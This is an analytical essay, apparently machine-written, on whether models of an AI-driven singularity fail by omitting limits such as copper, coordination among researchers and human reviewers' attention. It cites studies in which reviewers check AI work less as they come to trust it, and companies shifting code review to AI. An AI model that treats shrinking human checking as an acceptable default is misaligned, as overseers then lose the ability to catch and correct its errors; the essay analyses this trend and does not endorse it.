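| 25% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

In the 8.5-fold case, people's work takes up 85% of the shortened cycle. Doubling the AI's speed would raise the speed-up only to 9.2, while halving the time people need would raise it to almost 15. More reviewers would let the laboratory run more projects at once, but they would shorten a single project only if they could divide the work between them.

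The limit of 10 no longer holds if the laboratory removes people from the process or lets AI do the checking. If AI took over nine tenths of the human part, also at fifty times human speed, the human share would fall to 1% and research would run 34 times as fast. Any fixed amount of human time left in each cycle would still set a minimum generation time.

### Attention and trust in the equations

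*GATE* has no equation for attention, trust or people's capacity to absorb change. Workers whose jobs AI takes over either move to other tasks at once or never work again, so the model can't represent limits on how fast they retrain. The documentation describes this as a weakness and cites a large literature in which labour economists model job search and moves between industries.

Hanson thought that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer. One of his examples is the slow training of professionals who understand both computers and their own field. He did not include this argument in his equations.

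Erdil and Besiroglu come closer by including human supervision and decision-making in f, the share of tasks that AI can't take over. But f stays the same however much work AI produces. In reality, reviewers could run out of time as the work piled up, or check less of it as they came to trust the AI.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) formally models this last effect, but for one reviewer rather than an economy. A reviewer who overrates the AI checks less and lets more errors through. In one test, reviewers were told that the AI's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later correction, assuming each error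 takes 600 minutes to fix. The reviewers were apparently AI models working from a prompt, so the test can't show how quickly people come to trust AI.

*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for when reviewers can stop checking a type of task. They can stop after about 3/q checks without finding an error, where q is the error rate they will accept. To accept one error in a thousand, a laboratory would need about 3,000 clean checks. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work, or ten hours for each of a hundred reviewers. This is a small amount of work to do once, but if every new AI system needed fresh checks, the laboratory would have to repeat it in every round of improvement.

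### A company that ran short of reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed, and gave them a year to do it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. Reviewing changed as follows:

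| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these shares and the 3.1-fold growth imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Careful attention per person was therefore close to fixed, as the calculation with a constant human share assumes.

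But the shortage of attention didn't stop code changes from going through. AI reviewed most of them, and people approved much of the rest without comment. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later undid. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are coarse and could miss security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. Still, this company got around the limit by giving less attention to each change, with no sudden drop in quality.

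Attention also doesn't fully explain why output only doubled. Developers took time to learn the tools, with an estimated gain of about 1.5-fold after three months and twofold after nine. AI also helped much more in newer parts of the code than in older ones. A shortage of computing is an unlikely explanation, because the company didn't cap use of its AI tools, and monthly spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold gain to AI itself. They think the company was unusually well placed to benefit, so other firms may gain less.

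People are unlikely to keep checking all AI-written work because there is so much of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for 14 billion a year. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one academic author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of reviewing. He expects AI eventually to review papers as well as write them.

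### Inside an AI laboratory

According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, and The Next Web reports that it already has.

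Here too, AI is taking over some of the checking. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. People had missed these bugs, so AI review adds something to human review. The test doesn't show that AI could replace human review, because it didn't measure how many bugs people catch that the AI misses.

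Judgement may be harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic still sees people as better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The comparison favours the AI, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have chosen better and used another copy of Claude as the judge, so the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

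Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because people could spend most of their time on the few per cent of work that sets the direction. But if people must still do a fixed share of the original work, the speed-up has a limit. If setting the direction takes 5% of the original research cycle and people can't do it any faster, the cycle can become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but further acceleration would require the human share to keep shrinking.

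A shortage of compute could also produce much more code but only somewhat faster research. Anthropic notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and that chips or energy may be the real constraint. If so, instant review would help little, because experiments would still have to wait for compute. Laboratories could tell the two explanations apart by recording how long finished work waits for a person and how long approved experiments wait for a machine.

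## The argument that the omissions undermine the models

Some critics object to singularity models as a class, arguing that a few equations leave out most of what determines how fast technology advances, so we can learn little about the world from the results. Kay Hamacher made this objection at a 2005 symposium in Frankfurt, whose proceedings appeared as *The future of life and the future of our civilization* (2006). According to Sandberg, Hamacher thought the models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were too coarse as economic models because they ignored coordination problems, competition, resource allocation and sociology. In Moravec's equations, for example, more knowledge immediately produces faster computers, without anyone having to order them or compete for factories.

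### Hamacher's market

Hamacher proposed a different kind of model, which economists call a cobweb model. They have used it for farm products such as pigs, where producers decide how much to produce before they know the price. Each round has two steps:

pₜ₊₁ = D(qₜ)

qₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(pₜ₊₁)

D(q) is the price buyers will pay when the quantity on sale is q. S⁻¹(p) is the quantity producers will supply at price p. Each round's quantity therefore sets the price, which sets the next round's quantity.

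Suppose chip makers produce one more unit for each extra dollar on the price, and each extra unit lowers the price by 50 cents. If output starts eight units too high, the price is $4 too low, so the next round's output is four units too low, then two too high, and the market settles. If each extra unit lowers the price by a full dollar, output swings between eight units too high and eight too low forever, and if it lowers the price by $1.50, the swings grow.

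If the curves bend, the market can become chaotic. Let q be output as a share of the most the market could hold, and suppose buyers pay 4q(1 − q), because the product is worth more when more people use it, until there is a glut. Producers then supply a quantity equal to the price. If one such market starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, eight rounds later the first sells 0.45 and the second 0.72. On average an error in the starting figure doubles every round, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten rounds. (These numbers are illustrations, not Hamacher's.)

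Hamacher called the point where forecasts fail a time horizon. Sandberg reports that such horizons became more likely as Hamacher varied the model to imitate one technology replacing another, as AI might replace human work. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of when an intelligence explosion would happen, but the model can't show whether competition or poor coordination would slow one. The quantity it tracks varies within fixed bounds, and technology never improves. As Sandberg describes it, the model also has no term for sociology or for coordination among researchers.

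The producers in this model also naively expect the latest price to last. *Cobweb theory, market stability, and price expectations* describes how economists later gave producers more sophisticated expectations. A chip maker that sees a glut coming will order less equipment, which dampens the swings.

### Critics with other targets

Other well-known criticisms deal less with people and resources. In 1998, in comments on Vinge's essay that Hanson collected online, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas that people call a singularity. As Sandberg notes, these are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. This conceptual distinction matters for omissions because a limit that stops an intelligence explosion may not make the future more predictable. Hamacher's market, for example, has a prediction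 horizon without any acceleration.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) argues mainly from the shape of growth curves. He says that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be the start of an S-curve. He calculates that when an exponential overshoots the matching S-curve by 15%, growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold rise. For American oil production, he puts the ceiling at about 14 times the level of the early 1930s, when cars had almost finished replacing horses. He concludes that a trend that already seriously affects society has roughly this much growth left.

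But the same arithmetic can't set a maximum for the ceiling. An exponential overshoots an S-curve by a fraction d when the S-curve is at d/(1 + d) of its ceiling. If a series still matches an exponential to within 5%, the ceiling is at least 21 times the present level, but it could be a million times that level. Modis gets his maximum by assuming separately that growth below a tenth of its final size can't affect society much, just as a seedling is too small to matter in a forest.

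His forecasts for computing were too low. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold, but Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has about 30 times as many as Intel's Poulson of 2012, the newest chip on his chart (though the M3 Max also handles graphics). He predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. His curve for AIDS was much more accurate. Fitted to data up to 1988, it predicted that the disease's share of American deaths would level off at 2.3%, which matched the data for the next several years.

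Modis does make one argument about people, that society restrains trends that get out of hand. American road deaths stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 people for about six decades from the mid-1920s, although the number of cars kept growing. Nuclear power spread unusually fast in the 1970s, and environmentalists then slowed it down. If AI provoked a similar reaction, this limit would tighten as growth sped up. Neither *GATE* nor the research equation has a term for such a reaction. But Modis doesn't say how strong it would be or what would trigger it, and he attributes the fall in road deaths after 1980 to people travelling by plane instead.

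Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, returns to a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe that people had used as part of the evidence for runaway growth. He says that a runaway trend would have produced five more by now and that none has appeared. This counts against extending that particular trend, but not against an equation for AI research, which doesn't depend on the list. The finding also depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone. Sandberg warns that such lists are easy to cherry-pick and that recent events may look more dramatic than they are.

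The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denies that progress has accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less change. A reader commented on the article that past acceleration would only be supporting evidence for a singularity, since an AI could start improving itself whether or not earlier technology had sped up.

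Two of Nordmann's examples do concern human limits. Between 2002 and 2006, the rate at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer rose from 2 to 40 bits a minute, and some enthusiasts expected it to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that they ignored how hard a person has to concentrate to send each bit. He also says that doctors already have more data on their patients' bodies than they can use. In both cases, measuring only the machine's output misses a shortage of human attention or understanding.

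### Thorstad and the evidence for growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether it would then improve as fast as supporters of the hypothesis expect. Supporters usually expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims so unlikely at the outset that they need very strong evidence. Past growth isn't enough evidence, because population growth also accelerated and then slowed.

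He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going.

The semiconductor figures weaken the case for an explosion less than they seem to. With a doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while the 18-fold rise in research effort was just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in chips, so the ratio λ/β in the research equation is about 5, far above the borderline of 1. If better chips could supply the extra researchers, as they might once AI can do the research, the feedback would be strong even though ideas had become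 much harder to find. This calculation ignores the factories and equipment that chip research also needs, and AI algorithms may behave differently.

Recent models of AI research represent Thorstad's point about ideas with the parameter β, so they do not omit it. His demand for evidence still applies, because nobody has measured λ or β for research that AI does alone.

### The argument in four premises

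To show that an omission undermines a model's conclusion, a critic needs four premises:

1. The model leaves out a real limit.
2. The limit binds within the range of growth that people claim on the basis of the model.
3. Growth can't itself remove the limit.
4. The limit changes the conclusion and not only the date.

These premises hold up better for some limits than for others. Coordination among researchers is a social limit, copper is a material one, and people's attention for checking AI's work is a psychological one.

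Modellers often concede premise 1. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) deliberately leaves out the means of production, demography and links between economic sectors. It argues that intelligence approaching infinity would have a huge impact whatever those links are. That is true, but intelligence may never reach that point if its growth depends on chips made by the sectors omitted from the model.

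Moravec and Kurzweil leave out all three limits. The later research equation includes coordination through λ, so premise 1 is false there. A critic can still say that a constant λ is wrong for a billion AI researchers, but that is an objection to how the model treats coordination, not to its omission. *GATE* leaves out attention, and it leaves out copper unless a user adds it as a fixed input.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how much growth people are claiming. With today's designs, the copper in use and in usable deposits is enough for an economy roughly seven to eight times larger, which growth of 30% a year would reach in about eight years. So copper would limit growth well before output rose a hundredfold, but it wouldn't stop growth from passing 30% a year. Human attention is already a limit at some software companies, where AI writes more code than people can review carefully. Nobody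 knows how many AI researchers it would take for coordination to become a limit.

Critics and modellers disagree most about premise 3. If deposits ran out while output grew by 30% a year, the copper used per unit of output would have to fall by 23% a year. Manufacturers could manage that for a while by switching to aluminium cables, but copper is harder to replace in some uses. AI researchers might develop better tools for working together, but the tools would have to improve fast enough to keep up with the number of researchers. AI can also take over much of the checking, but people still have to decide to rely on it. If its mistakes alarm them, they may check more, and growth will have tightened the limit.

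For premise 4, take the basic equation with k = 0.1 a year. In Trammell's example, coordination tools that keep up with the research force leave r at 1.2, and tools that fall behind lower it to 1.08 or 1. The table shows how many years A takes to reach each level:

| Level of A | r = 1.2 | r = 1.08 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 53 | 69 |
| Infinity | 50 | 125 | Never |

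Poor coordination can refute the claim that A will become infinite, but it delays a tenfold improvement by five years at most. If human checking remains a fixed share of research, it caps the speed of research, which can refute a claim of endless acceleration but not one of a modest speed-up. If copper had no substitute, the economy would stop growing at about eight times its present size, which allows some years of explosive growth but rules out a hundredfold rise.

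The argument is therefore effective against particular claims. Showing that a model is incomplete establishes only premise 1, which nearly everyone accepts.

### Models that hold for a limited range

The usual reply is that a model can be useful without being right forever. Sandberg describes how the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen reject any equation in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. He answers that nobody has to apply a growth equation for all time. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, yet it predicts the motion of planets very well. In a growth model, an infinite value probably marks the point where factors the model omits take over, and the model's predictions for the years before it may still be accurate.

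Some modellers interpret their own results this way. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted population and economic data with curves that become infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret that date as a transition to a different kind of behaviour, and the finite size of the real world would smooth out the transition. Ord makes the related point that growth without a singularity can still be fast enough to transform the world.

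Critics can answer that modellers must show, rather than assume, that a model fits well over the range they care about. Astronomers have tested Newton's theory at the distances where they use it, but nobody has tested a growth model of AI research at the point where AI does all the research, because that hasn't happened. A good fit to past data is weak evidence, since a limit that didn't constrain growth in the past wouldn't show up in that data.

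*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concedes much of this. Its models contain no external limiting factors, which it considers the real causes of change, so the dates they give have almost nothing to do with constraints. It also finds that a slowdown may be very hard to infer from the data. On an S-curve, the warning can be short. When an exponential overshoots the S-curve by only 5%, which measurement error could easily hide, the S-curve is about 4.3 doubling times from its midpoint, where its percentage growth rate is half the exponential's. For something that doubles every year, that is little more than four years.

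The limited-range reply therefore needs evidence from outside the growth curve. Modellers could check how much copper is left, how quickly factories can expand and how much work reviewers can handle, and then estimate how long each limit is likely to take to start slowing growth. They should also state the range before they see how well the model does. Otherwise, they can dismiss any failure by saying it fell outside the range, as a defender of the 1960 population curve could have done once the birth rate fell.

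### Who has to supply the numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics seldom quantify their limits. It is much easier to say that regulation or scarce resources will stop explosive growth than to say at what level of output. This criticism applies to Nordmann and, going by Sandberg's account, to Hamacher. It applies less to Modis, who gave numbers, though some of them turned out to be wrong. Thorstad gives figures for falling research productivity but doesn't use them to estimate the level at which AI progress would stop.

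Thorstad would reply that the burden of proof lies with those who predict extraordinary growth. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a model shows an explosion is likely. He doesn't need to know where growth would stop to point out that nobody has shown it will continue a thousandfold. But he also says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and a lack of evidence for the hypothesis can't establish that. Modis needs numbers even more, because he says that a singularity can't happen.

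Leaving out a limit because nobody can measure it also amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Erdil and Besiroglu have no good estimate of the share of tasks that people will keep, although their conclusion about regulation depends on it. Critics can at least calculate how strong an unmeasured limit would have to be to cap the speedup at a given level. To keep research from ever becoming more than five times faster, for instance, people would have to keep a fifth of the original work and do it no faster than before. Both sides could then argue about whether a fifth is plausible.

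### Omissions that make growth look slower

Modellers also leave out effects that would speed up growth. *GATE* omits AI's effect on research outside computing. Sandberg describes another model by Hanson, in which machine intelligence makes the economy grow at least ten times faster, with doubling times of months. Technological progress doesn't speed up with the economy in that model, and if it did, the transition would be even faster. Sandberg also observes that economists usually choose equations for knowledge that rule out explosive growth from the start.

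An omission like this can even change whether a limit prevents explosive growth or only ends it. On the curve with r = 1.2 and k = 0.1, a hard stop at 50 times the starting level prevents output from ever growing by 30% a year. If the model has left out something that doubles k, growth passes 30% before output is four times its starting level, and output doesn't reach the stop until more than seven years later. A critic who tests a limit on an incomplete model may therefore wrongly conclude that it prevents explosive growth.

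Critics can answer that missing accelerators and missing limits don't cancel out. In the same example, doubling k brings seven years of explosive growth, but output still stops at 50 times its starting level and reaches that level in half the time. Faster growth would also use up copper sooner and leave less time to find substitutes or train reviewers. A modeller who adds research outside computing therefore has more reason to add material limits too.
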